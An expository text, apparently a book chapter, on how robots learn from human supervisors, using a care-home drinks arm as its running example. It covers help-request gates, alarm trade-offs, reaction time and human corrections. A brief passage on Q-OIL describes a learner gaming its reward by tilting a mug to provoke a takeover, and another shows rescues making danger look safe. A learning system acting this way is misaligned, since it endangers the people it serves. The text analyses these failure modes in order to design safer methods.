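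The robot's uncertainty is a useful warning only if unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones. Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep well away from danger, and acknowledge that this assumption fails when a task requires getting close to it. Every handover brings the mug to someone's fingers, so the riskiest moment soon becomes one of the most familiar to the robot.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine doubt, which they call novelty, with an estimate of risk:

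risk = 1 − estimated chance that the learner completes the task from here

The risk estimate gives less weight to later successes. The learner asks for help when novelty or risk exceeds its own threshold. It regains control only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below a second, stricter threshold, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

The program sets the thresholds according to how often the supervisor can accept requests. If the limit is 1% of steps, it sets them so that 1% of past states exceed each one. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

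Hoque and colleagues compared four gates on this task. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The last column shows results from a test in which ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots at once.

| Gate | Success alone after training | Takeovers per attempt | Steps steered by the person per attempt | Successes with three robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.89 | 19.8 | 3.0 |
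| LazyDAgger | 48% | 1.46 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 1.49 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.88 | 43.6 | 9.2 |

Removing either the novelty check or the risk check cut ThriftyDAgger's success to 49%, so both mattered. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least but kept them at the controls longest. By the figures in the table, it takes less of the person's time overall than SafeDAgger if each switch takes more than about 8 steps, and less than HG-DAgger if each switch takes more than about 38.

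When the robots decided when to ask for help, the volunteers also played a memory game between requests. They found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and couldn't play. However, a robot that needed help sometimes had to wait while the person was helping another. A drinks arm would need its fallback action during that wait.

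### What moving the threshold does

Suppose the drinks arm has a gate that checks each handover before the arm lifts the mug. It catches 95% of dangerous handovers and falsely flags 10% of safe ones. Of 200 handovers a day, 4 are dangerous and 196 are safe, so

requests = 4 × 0.95 + 196 × 0.10 = 23.4 a day

missed dangers = 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a day

Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also flags more safe handovers. To see how many, suppose the danger scores of safe and dangerous handovers follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The rest of the trade-off then follows from the first pair of figures:

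| Dangerous handovers caught | Safe handovers flagged | Requests a day | Requests that are real dangers | Missed dangers in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9% | 7 | 47% | 24 |
| 90% | 5% | 13 | 27% | 12 |
| 95% | 10% | 23 | 16% | 6 |
| 99% | 27% | 58 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 57% | 115 | 3% | 0.1 |

Each additional danger caught takes more requests as the share of dangers caught rises. Going from 80% to 90% takes about 16 extra requests per additional danger caught, going from 95% to 99% takes over 200, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 1,600. If the carers can't handle 58 requests a day, giving the gate better information, such as from a sensor for how full the mug is, would help more than lowering the threshold.

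The figures in the table are calculated as if carers respond correctly to every request. If they handle only 95% of the requests about real dangers correctly, the gate and carers together intercept about 90% of dangers instead of 95%, and uncaught errors in 30 days rise from 6 to nearly 12. Frequent false alarms make mistakes by carers more likely, because a carer who has just answered five needless requests may approve the sixth without looking closely.

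The problem gets worse as the arm improves. If only one handover in 1,000 is dangerous, the same gate still makes about 20 requests a day, but fewer than one in 100 of them involves a dangerous handover. The trainer then has to recalibrate the gate or accept the false alarms.

A limit on requests can also conflict with a limit on harm. Suppose a batch of slippery mugs makes 40 handovers a day dangerous, and the program adjusts its threshold to stay within 23 requests a day. At least 17 dangerous handovers then go ahead without a request, even if the gate ranks every case perfectly. When a user is nearby, the trainer should first set the acceptable number of missed dangers, then either provide enough staff to answer the requests or reduce the number of handovers.

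Using both kinds of gate can help. If a carer also watches every handover and independently catches 95% of the dangers that the machine gate misses, only 0.3 dangers go uncaught in 30 days, on average. But the two gates are unlikely to be fully independent. A loose lid that looks locked can fool both the camera and the carer, and a carer who trusts the machine gate may watch less closely.

### Reaction time and attention

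A robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre during a one-second reaction, before it starts to brake. If a carer first notices a problem when the mug is 10 cm from the user's hand, they can stop the arm in time only if it is moving at less than about 10 cm/s. At higher speeds, the carer has to anticipate the problem or rely on an automatic safeguard.

One second is also optimistic for someone who isn't concentrating on the arm. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but a carer whom the gate calls from another task may not respond immediately. Supervisors who are watching may also wait too long, since they tend to step in only after progress has stalled.

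Attention fades even when watching is a person's only task. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed considerably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Watching the drinks arm is similarly uneventful.

The best-known failure of a human gate happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency action for one second to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before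 impact.

The safety driver was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

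The crash shows that two safeguards can depend on each other. The delay reduced false alarms on the assumption that a driver was watching, but the driver was relying on the car. If a drinks arm's gate has a high threshold because a carer is present, the care home has to make sure the carer is watching, by keeping shifts short and occasionally staging errors with cold water.

### Seeing the mistake before it happens

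Newer methods still build on both kinds of gate. *CubeDAgger* (2025) starts from EnsembleDAgger's two thresholds. The expert supplies an action at every step, so control can switch without waiting for them to decide and react, but they have to keep steering even when the learner is in control. HG-DAgger remains a standard comparison for methods in which the person decides when to take over, and some recent systems train a program to make that decision instead.

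*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a method that lets the person decide when to take over and gives them more warning. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, 1.5 seconds ahead. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the robot. The headset keeps showing what the policy would do, and the operator lets go once the plan looks acceptable. PHIL doesn't alert the operator when the robot needs correction, so someone still has to watch.

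At 0.5 m/s, a 1.5-second preview shows up to 75 cm of movement. But the policy makes a new plan every half second and discards the rest of the old one, so a mistake that first appears in the new plan could begin almost immediately, leaving no time to react. The preview gives the full 1.5 seconds of warning only if successive plans agree. It shows where the gripper will move and whether it will open, but not how the tea or the user's hand will move.

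Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four real tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot into a pot, with five correction sessions for each condition. Compared with HG-DAgger, average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. The preview was only part of the reason, because PHIL also trains the policy to prefer each correction to the plan that the operator rejected. These are the averages over the four tasks with the fewest demonstrations:

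| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections | 37% | 40% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans | 31% | 54% |

With ordinary copying, the preview made little difference. All these figures measure success after training. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes the preview prevented while people were supervising, and a harm budget requires that number. Researchers could run a trial with cold drinks and count spills with and without the headset.

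### Choosing what to ask for

The carer doesn't always have to take over when the arm requests help. The arm could show the carer a planned handover and ask for a yes or no, ask which of two plans is safer, or ask the carer to guide it through the movement. Suppose a yes or no takes 5 seconds and a full correction takes a minute. Responding to all 23 daily requests with a full correction would take 23 minutes. But only about four of them involve real danger. If the arm asks for approval first and requests a correction only after a "no", the total is about 6 minutes.

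In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what form. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a form of question by weighing what it learned from earlier answers, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort the answer takes. It also occasionally tries forms it has rarely used.

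A "no" shows that an action is unacceptable but not how bad it is, and the program treats the action as severely bad. After a correction, the program assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable too. This cautious assumption can rule out many safe actions.

In a study with 30 people, a real arm delivered a soft toy and a rigid box past fragile objects. People judged proposed actions in a simulation on a screen, and guided the arm by hand when it asked for a demonstration or correction. After training, the average penalty for collisions was:

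| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing both situation and form | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| An earlier method that also varies the form | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Random situations, varied form | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |

Choosing the situations well clearly mattered. The advantage over the earlier method was only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The differences in workload were also small, although people found approvals significantly less work than demonstrations.

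The method assumes that people answer immediately and correctly, and Anand and colleagues tested it only on a grid of separate positions. The way the drinks arm asks for help also has to fit the time available. It can ask the carer to approve an action while the mug is on the table, but once the mug is tilting over someone's lap, the carer needs to take over at once.

### Asking about treatments and diagnoses

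The same choice arises when a program recommends a medical treatment. The program is given a patient's details, picks one treatment and learns how that patient does, but not how the patient would have done on another treatment. Researchers call this kind of problem a *contextual bandit*. Standard methods try treatments whose effects are uncertain in order to learn about them, which can harm the patient.

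Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, add an expert. For each action, the program calculates the highest and lowest reward consistent with what it has learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. It picks the action with the highest possible reward, and asks the expert if

highest plausible reward − lowest plausible reward ≥ Δ

If the true rewards lie within the calculated ranges, the program never chooses an action by itself that is more than Δ worse than the best one. In the simplest version of the problem, with rewards that depend linearly on *d* features, Su and colleagues prove that

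questions ≤ 10 × *β* × *d* / Δ²

where *β* is at least 1 and grows slowly with the number of decisions. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of questions that the bound allows.

The expert can give three kinds of answer: an action alone, an action whose outcome the program then sees, or a predicted reward for every action. In tests on artificial data, the program stopped asking after about 100 decisions when the expert gave an action alone, and after fewer than 30 with the other two kinds. But with the first two kinds it earned less total reward than a program that never asked, because the simulated expert often chose badly. Su and colleagues simulated the expert with a formula under which someone choosing among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 would pick the best only 58% of the time.

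The program did better with an expert than without one on data about heart disease, medical images and robots picking up food. Surprisingly, the expert's most informative answers did not give the best results. The program used them to predict rewards with a linear model, which fitted these data poorly. Learning which action the expert chose worked better. In the two medical tests, the expert always gave the correct diagnosis, which no real doctor could do.

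Those two tests used a Δ of 0.625. At that setting, the guarantee would allow the program to choose a treatment that works for 35% of patients when another works for 97%. A much smaller Δ would be safer, but at 0.1, with the 12 features in the heart disease model, the bound allows at least 12,000 questions. The experiment had a little over 300 decisions, so the program could ask every time and still stay within the bound.

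## Learning the right lesson from a correction

When the carer takes over, the arm gets a recording of a near miss and the carer's correction. Suppose the arm makes ten decisions a second. It carries a mug towards the user without trouble for six seconds, then tilts it for one second before the carer seizes the arm, levels the mug and finishes the handover in another three seconds. The recording contains 60 steps of ordinary carrying, 10 of tilting and 30 of the carer's movements, ending in a successful handover. Training methods differ in which of these steps they use and how they interpret them.

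### Copy, blame or store

HG-DAgger trains the arm to copy the carer's correction by adding the carer's 30 steps to the demonstrations, and it discards the ten steps before them. The arm learns how to level a tilted mug, but nothing in the new data trains it to avoid tilting the mug.

The timing of a takeover also suggests that whatever the arm had just been doing was bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use this in *Learning from Interventions*. Their learner copies the carer's actions and also estimates how good its own actions are. These estimates must be low for actions just before a takeover and high enough for actions that the carer let pass.

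RLIF, a later method, turns the same idea into a reward. The learner receives a negative reward just before each takeover, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) passes part of that penalty back to earlier steps. If the last tilting step gets a penalty of 1 and the penalty shrinks by 5% with each step further back, the first tilting step gets 0.63 and the first step of the handover only 0.03. Both methods treat the absence of a takeover as approval, so a carer who overlooks a dangerous movement teaches the arm that the movement was acceptable.

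*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method that keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and also receives the person's steps from each takeover. The other receives all steps taken during training, both the person's and the robot's. Each round of training draws half its examples from each store, so the person's steps count for more. If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second 30,000, training uses each takeover step 11 times as often as each of the robot's own.

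From these examples the learner estimates the *value* of an action in a state, which is the total reward it can expect afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. It adjusts each estimate towards

reward now + *γ* × value of the learner's own next action in the next state

where *γ* is a little below 1. The only reward for finishing a task is a 1 at the moment of success, which a separate image classifier detects.

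With this method, robots reached 100% success on all 12 individual tasks, after one to 2.5 hours of training for all but one of them. These are four of the tasks, compared with policies that copied a similar amount of human data:

| Task | Training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an object between two robot arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
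| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit part of a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The robots got faster because their reward shrank with time, which made a quick success worth more than a slow one. Speed is useful in a factory, but the same reward would also give an arm carrying a full mug an incentive to hurry. A low-level controller limited the robots' movements during contact, and the arm would need the same limits.

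### How rescues can make danger look safe

If the carer always steps in successfully, tilting the mug is followed by a successful handover in the recordings. A learner that judges actions by how attempts ended will then give high ratings to the steps that led to danger.

Suppose the arm can approach the user slowly, in 100 steps, or quickly, in 80. The quick approach tips the mug in 30% of attempts and the slow one in 1%. A tipped mug always spills unless the carer steps in, and a rescue takes 20 extra steps. With a reward of 1 for success and *γ* = 0.99, the two approaches are worth:

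| Approach | With a carer who always rescues | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Slow | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The learner would choose the quick approach while the carer is there, and that choice becomes the worse one as soon as the carer leaves. (The spill itself costs nothing here except the missed reward, so the example understates the danger.)

HIL-SERL has some protection, because its formula uses the value of the learner's own next action instead of the carer's. But most of the examples with a tilted mug are the carer's successful ones, and a neural network may rate the arm's own actions too highly because they look similar to the carer's. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections and warn operators against repeatedly making long rescues that end in success, since these inflate the value estimates, particularly early in training. That is good advice when a plug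 misses its socket, but a carer holding hot tea over someone's lap should finish the rescue even if it inflates the estimates.

Two methods from 2026 change the learning rule instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, separate the carer's steps from the steps that made them necessary. Only the carer's part of a successful takeover joins the successful demonstrations. From these, the learner works out a *reference action* for each state, meaning roughly what a person would do there. It then takes up to ten of the robot's own actions immediately before the takeover and applies the penalty

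max(0, *c* + value of the robot's action − value of the reference action)

The penalty disappears only once the robot's action scores at least *c* below the reference action, where *c* is the small cost of each step. In the example, all ten tilting steps end up scoring lower than what the carer would have done, even though the handover succeeded.

The robot in these experiments made ten decisions a second, so a ten-step penalty reaches back one second. If the carer needs two seconds to react, the penalty misses the action that started the trouble. If the carer reacts in 0.3 seconds, the penalty may also cover seven harmless actions.

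The supervisor can also mark a state as unrecoverable. The state then gets the value of receiving the step penalty from then on and never succeeding. This stops the learner from overrating hopeless situations, but it gives a jammed plug and a scalded user the same value. For the drinks arm, the designer would have to replace the step penalty with a much larger penalty for injuries.

ReF-HIL also draws a "fence" around the actions people tend to choose in each state. The policy can look for a better action than the person's inside the fence, but the learner lowers the value of actions outside it according to their distance from the reference action. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at 92% to 100%. Without the guidance on values, success at routing two cables fell from 95% to 47%. Removing the fence lowered success on four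 tasks but raised it from 95% to 100% on the fifth, assembling gears, possibly because the human corrections for that task were too inconsistent to be a good guide.

Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed alongside their study of supervisors, creates a similar hazard by design but contains it. It gives the learner a bonus *b* for every step under human control, to encourage it to explore what the person did. With a single value estimate, that bonus could also raise the estimated value of the steps before the takeover. If *b* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.99, the discounted bonuses for the carer's 30 steps add up to 2.6, far more than the reward of 1 for a successful handover. In the worst case, the last tilting step would be credited with nearly all of that 2.6, and the arm would learn to tilt the mug to make the carer take over.

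Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates, which it adjusts towards

*Q*_task: *r* + *γ* × *Q*_task(next state, learner's next action)

*Q*_optimistic: *r* + *b* × *m* + *γ* × *Q*_task(next state, learner's next action)

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *m* is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The policy favours actions with a high *Q*_optimistic. Because both formulas look ahead with *Q*_task, which contains no bonuses, each of the carer's steps gains 0.1 and the tilting steps gain nothing. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus makes up less of the training data and the two estimates converge.

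In a simple grid world, a learner with a single estimate overrated the squares it had visited and got stuck, while one with two estimates reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, success with two estimates stayed stable as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, but with one estimate it collapsed at the higher values. Unlike ReF-HIL, Q-OIL doesn't penalize the steps before a takeover. It keeps the bonus from reaching them but doesn't remove any credit they get from the rescue itself.

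### When people step in, and how well they correct

Q-OIL's study of eight supervisors recorded about 200,000 steps over 24 runs, around 40,000 of them under human control. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in once progress had stalled. They also measured how good the corrections were against a well-trained policy.

The corrections were often poor. On average, a person's action during a takeover put the robot on course to need 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations. In 83% of takeovers, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the well-trained policy, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in. In some corrections, the person also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

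A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than the alternatives. It predicts a takeover when the estimated value of the robot's state has risen by less than a threshold over a short period. On new data, it predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the robot's latest action was. But only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were right, so it leaves much about people's timing unexplained.

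A supervisor who watches the drinks arm for stalling may, like UniIntervene's risk score, miss a sudden danger such as a mug moving quickly towards the user's fingers. The effect on learning could be worse than the missed takeover. Few of the recorded takeovers would follow movements that were too fast, and most would follow stalling, so a method that treats whatever came before a takeover as a mistake would mainly teach the arm not to stall.

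How far this applies to a carer is uncertain. Nobody could get hurt in the simulation, and people were supposed to step in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow, which may partly explain the finding. A carer who sees steam rising from the mug may well react differently.

### Three ways to handle a clumsy correction

Corrections get clumsier as robots get more complicated. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid robot with jointed hands, which an operator controls through a headset and motion capture. The supervisor first pauses the robot while the operator copies its posture. Even skilled operators then often hesitate or pull the hand back before they start to help, which *ROVE* calls the adaptation phase.

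Its reward is −1 for each step, with a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation phase. The penalty counts against the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, which come before it, but not against the useful part of the correction, which comes after. This also removes the false credit from rescues.

*ROVE* then estimates values optimistically. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some state scored −10 and the other half −100. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −55. *ROVE* gives more weight to outcomes that beat the estimate than to those that fall short. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is −19. Clumsy recoveries therefore lower the estimate less, and the robot can learn from the best ones. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. A policy that simply copied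 the corrections did worse than the one the robot had started with.

An optimistic estimate works for handling bread because the robot can pick the bread up again. But if carers save half of all tipping mugs, an optimistic estimate makes a tipping mug look nearly safe, and a safety critic should err toward pessimism. A drinks arm could use an optimistic estimate to decide how to complete a handover and a separate, pessimistic one to decide what to avoid. The arm also couldn't pause while the carer gets ready, because the tea would keep pouring.

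Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a preference between two actions. At each step of a takeover, the program stores what the person did and what the policy would have done. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy then tries to reduce

*β* × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

Suppose the policy would have moved the arm at 50 cm/s and the carer moved it at 10. The expression in brackets is 40 for a speed of 50, 0 for 30 and −40 for 10. It is also −40 for a speed of 5, so the policy learns to slow down at least as much as the carer did, but not to match the carer exactly. The weight *β* depends on the state: it is larger where the person's action has a higher estimated value than the policy's current one, and it shrinks as that difference narrows.

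In one of their experiments, a robot had to move a sandbag, and operators normally steered it back towards a good path. In a second version, they only pulled it away to a safe area, as a frightened carer might snatch a mug from someone's lap. The success rate fell from 68% to 52%. With an earlier method that relies more on copying, it fell from 66% to 30%, presumably because the robot had learned to retreat.

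The third method comes from *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026). At every step, the learner compares its own action with the person's recorded action and copies whichever has the higher estimated value. A real robot using this method to insert a USB plug reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours.

However, the method learns those values from how each recorded attempt turned out, whoever was in control, and doesn't use labels that mark takeovers. The ten tilting steps therefore get full credit for the carer's rescue, a weakness that Luo, Wang and colleagues also point out. Wang and Wang plan to test which parts of the method matter but haven't yet reported any results.

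| Method | Steps just before a takeover | A clumsy correction |
|---|---|---|
| *ROVE* | Carry a failure penalty | Carries the penalty until it starts to help |
| OHP-RL | Count as ordinary experience | Loses influence once the policy's own action scores as well |
| Max-Q Selective Imitation | Get credit for the rescue | The learner ignores it if its own action scores higher |

Of the three, *ROVE*'s treatment of the steps before a takeover best suits a machine that can hurt people, provided someone can tell when the correction began to help. In one test, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success at the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts out of 20, which could be chance.

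### Inferring goals from a push

All these methods use a correction to improve particular actions. A correction can also be evidence of what the person wants, which may apply to many situations that are new to the arm. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Their robot uses a push to infer which features of its movement the person cares about, rather than resisting it as a disturbance, and updates its objective while still moving.

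Suppose the arm chooses its path by minimizing a weighted sum of two features, the seconds the mug spends above the user's lap and the length of the path in metres. A push changes the planned path into a corrected one, and a simple update is

new weight = old weight + *α* × (feature on planned path − feature on corrected path)

where *α* sets the speed of learning. If the carer's push shortens the time above the lap from 3 seconds to 1 and lengthens the path from 0.8 m to 1 m, then with *α* = 0.1 the weight on the lap rises by 0.2 and the weight on length falls by 0.02. The arm will now accept a longer route to keep the mug away from anyone's lap, including in places where nobody has pushed it.

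But one push changes many features at once. Moving the mug further from the table's edge may also bend the arm's elbow, and the arm could learn that the carer has a preference about the elbow's position. A 2018 follow-up limited each update to the feature that changed most, which reduced such unintended learning.

The carer may also push the arm because of something it has no feature for, such as a cat asleep on the user's lap. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well the features it knows explain a push. If none explains it well, the robot has reason to learn little from that push, instead of attributing it to whichever known feature fits best. The push still protects the cat at that moment, but the arm can't learn the general rule until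 someone gives it a new feature.

### Changing the scene instead of the robot

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) reduces the ambiguity in a different way. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture don't change, only the objects that moved can explain the correction.

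In one test, a simulated robot had to learn to avoid a laptop with a cup beside it. When the corrections moved the robot, none of the four models tested identified the laptop as the object to avoid, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When the corrections moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right rule. The two models that did not rely on hand-built relationships marked too wide an area as forbidden.

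People can make the edits in a headset with a virtual robot, so a carer could replace a full mug with an empty one, or move a child's chair, without anyone near the real arm. The evidence is limited so far because Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves. They plan to study whether other people would choose to correct the scene.

### Safety limits from directions alone

A wish to keep the mug away from a lap can still lose out to a strong enough wish for speed. A limit cannot. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, teach a robot such limits with corrections like "up" or "left", and ignore how hard the person pushes. The robot uses *model predictive control*, which means that it repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Every plan has to satisfy a limit of the form

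*f*₀ + *θ*₁*f*₁ + *θ*₂*f*₂ + … + *θ*ᵣ*f*ᵣ ≤ 0

where the *f*s are known features of the plan and the *θ*s are unknown weights. At first the robot considers every combination of weights within some range. It acts on a combination near the middle, and when the person corrects it, it discards all combinations under which the correction would have made no sense. For a correction of "up", these are the ones under which moving up would make the plan worse, taking both safety and the task into account.

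Choosing the middle guarantees that every correction removes at least a fraction 1/*r* of the remaining volume of possibilities, however unhelpful its direction, which limits the number of corrections needed. In a simulated example with five weights, each between −3 and 3, and a target region of radius 0.2, the formula gives a limit of 69 corrections, and the robot needed 25 to 30. The method can also detect when no combination in the range fits the corrections, which warns the designer that the features are wrong or the range is too narrow.

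Fifteen people tried the method. In two computer games, one with a drone and one with a robot arm, they succeeded in 89% of trials and needed about 16 corrections each time. They then pushed a real arm with their hands to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past it, which worked in 84% of trials with an average of seven corrections. The researchers kept the nozzle of the watering pot sealed during the lessons and opened it only once the person was satisfied with the movement. A carer could similarly keep a lid on the mug during lessons.

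These small numbers depend on demanding assumptions. People must correct the robot before it crosses the limit, which is hard for a carer who reacts late. Their corrections must also point the right way on average. A wrong correction can permanently rule out the true limit, and Xie and colleagues give such errors as the main reason for failed trials. The robot also learns the limit only where it has come close to it. The drone's targets were all above the gate it had to fly through, so it learned where the top edge was and almost nothing about the bottom. An arm that has only served people in armchairs may have learned nothing about the limit for someone lying in bed.

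### Counting successes instead of injuries

Nearly all the results in this research are success rates, training times and the share of steps under human control. An attempt can count as a success and still harm someone. In one of Q-OIL's tests, a robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker and succeeded if at least half the beans landed in the beaker. By that standard, a robot could succeed at pouring a mug of tea while spilling nearly half of it into someone's lap. Xie and colleagues' pouring task required more than 50 grams of water in the sink, regardless of how much landed elsewhere.

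ReF-HIL succeeded in all 60 final attempts at unscrewing a bottle cap, but at 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, 200 handovers a day would include almost ten failures.

The share of steps under human control doesn't measure harm either. It falls when the robot makes fewer mistakes, but also when the supervisor becomes more tolerant. HIL-SERL's operators deliberately intervene less as training goes on. In the published figures, a takeover that prevents a burn counts the same as one that only hurries along a slow robot.

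It is unknown whether the methods that learn fastest also cause the fewest dangerous actions during training. A method could reach 90% success in half the time by trying more violent movements. It is also unclear how often a robot repeats a dangerous mistake after a correction, which matters most when each correction may have followed a near miss. Researchers could find out by training several arms with cold water and the same number of takeovers, then recording how many spills occurred, where they landed, and how many repeated a mistake the carer had already corrected.

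## Sharing control between the person and the robot

During a takeover, the person steers and the robot's policy has no influence. In *shared autonomy*, also called shared control, the person and the robot control every movement together. If the person's hand wobbles on the joystick or the robot's policy drifts, the other's command corrects the movement before the error grows, so a takeover may never be needed.

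Much of this research concerns people with limited use of their arms or legs. Someone with a spinal cord injury might steer a robot arm on a wheelchair to fetch a drink, or steer the wheelchair itself through a doorway. The user then also supervises the robot. They are still the person closest to any spill, but they know what they want and can act on it at every moment.

### Blending two commands

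Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many kinds of assistance follow one rule:

*u* = (1 − *α*) × *u*_human + *α* × *u*_robot

Here *u*_human is the movement the person commands, *u*_robot is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has guessed, and *α* is the robot's share of control. At *α* = 0 the person steers alone, which is called *teleoperation*, and at *α* = 1 the robot steers alone.

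If the robot has guessed correctly, blending reduces noise. When a shaky hand on the joystick would send the robot 4 cm/s off course, an *α* of 0.75 cuts the deviation to 1 cm/s.

A wrong guess is more serious. Suppose there are two cups 40 cm ahead of the gripper, a glass of water 30 cm to the left and a mug of hot tea 30 cm to the right. The user steers towards the water at 10 cm/s, which means 8 cm/s forward and 6 cm/s to the left. The robot guesses that the user wants the tea, so its command is 8 cm/s forward and 6 cm/s to the right. The gripper moves sideways as follows:

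| *α* | User steers straight at the water | User pushes as hard left as possible (10 cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 cm/s left | 6 cm/s left |
| 0.5 | No sideways movement | 2 cm/s left |
| 0.75 | 3 cm/s right | 2 cm/s right |
| 1 | 6 cm/s right | 6 cm/s right |

Above 0.5, the gripper moves towards the tea while the user steers towards the water. Above 0.625, no push can turn it left unless the robot changes its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, except in contrived cases, the user can always get a stalled blended arm moving again, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will move in the right direction.

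Designers usually let *α* rise with the robot's confidence. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the guessed goal and *D* is a cut-off. If *D* is 1 m and *α* equals the confidence, *α* starts at 0.5 and the gripper moves straight ahead. After 20 cm, *α* has risen to 0.64 and the gripper begins to drift towards the tea, which raises the robot's confidence further.

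Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people use their body movements to make a robot arm grasp the farther of two objects. A timid mode never took full control, while an aggressive mode took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30 seconds. On hard tasks, the aggressive mode was faster for every user when the robot guessed correctly. Overall, it saved time only if the robot guessed wrong in less than 16% of cases.

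That break-even point implies that a wrong guess wasted about five times as much time as a correct one saved. The ratio would be far higher if a wrong guess scalded someone. If a wrong guess does 100 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the aggressive mode is worthwhile only when the robot is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot can often help without choosing a goal. Both cups are ahead of the gripper, so moving forward is useful whichever one the user wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a system that keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

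expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of the action for that goal)

When each cup has a 50% probability, the sideways parts of the robot's help cancel and only the forward part remains. Suppose each push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the water as from someone who wants the other cup. After two such pushes, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability that the person wants the water is 90%. The robot's sideways help is then 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6, or 4.8 cm/s to the left.

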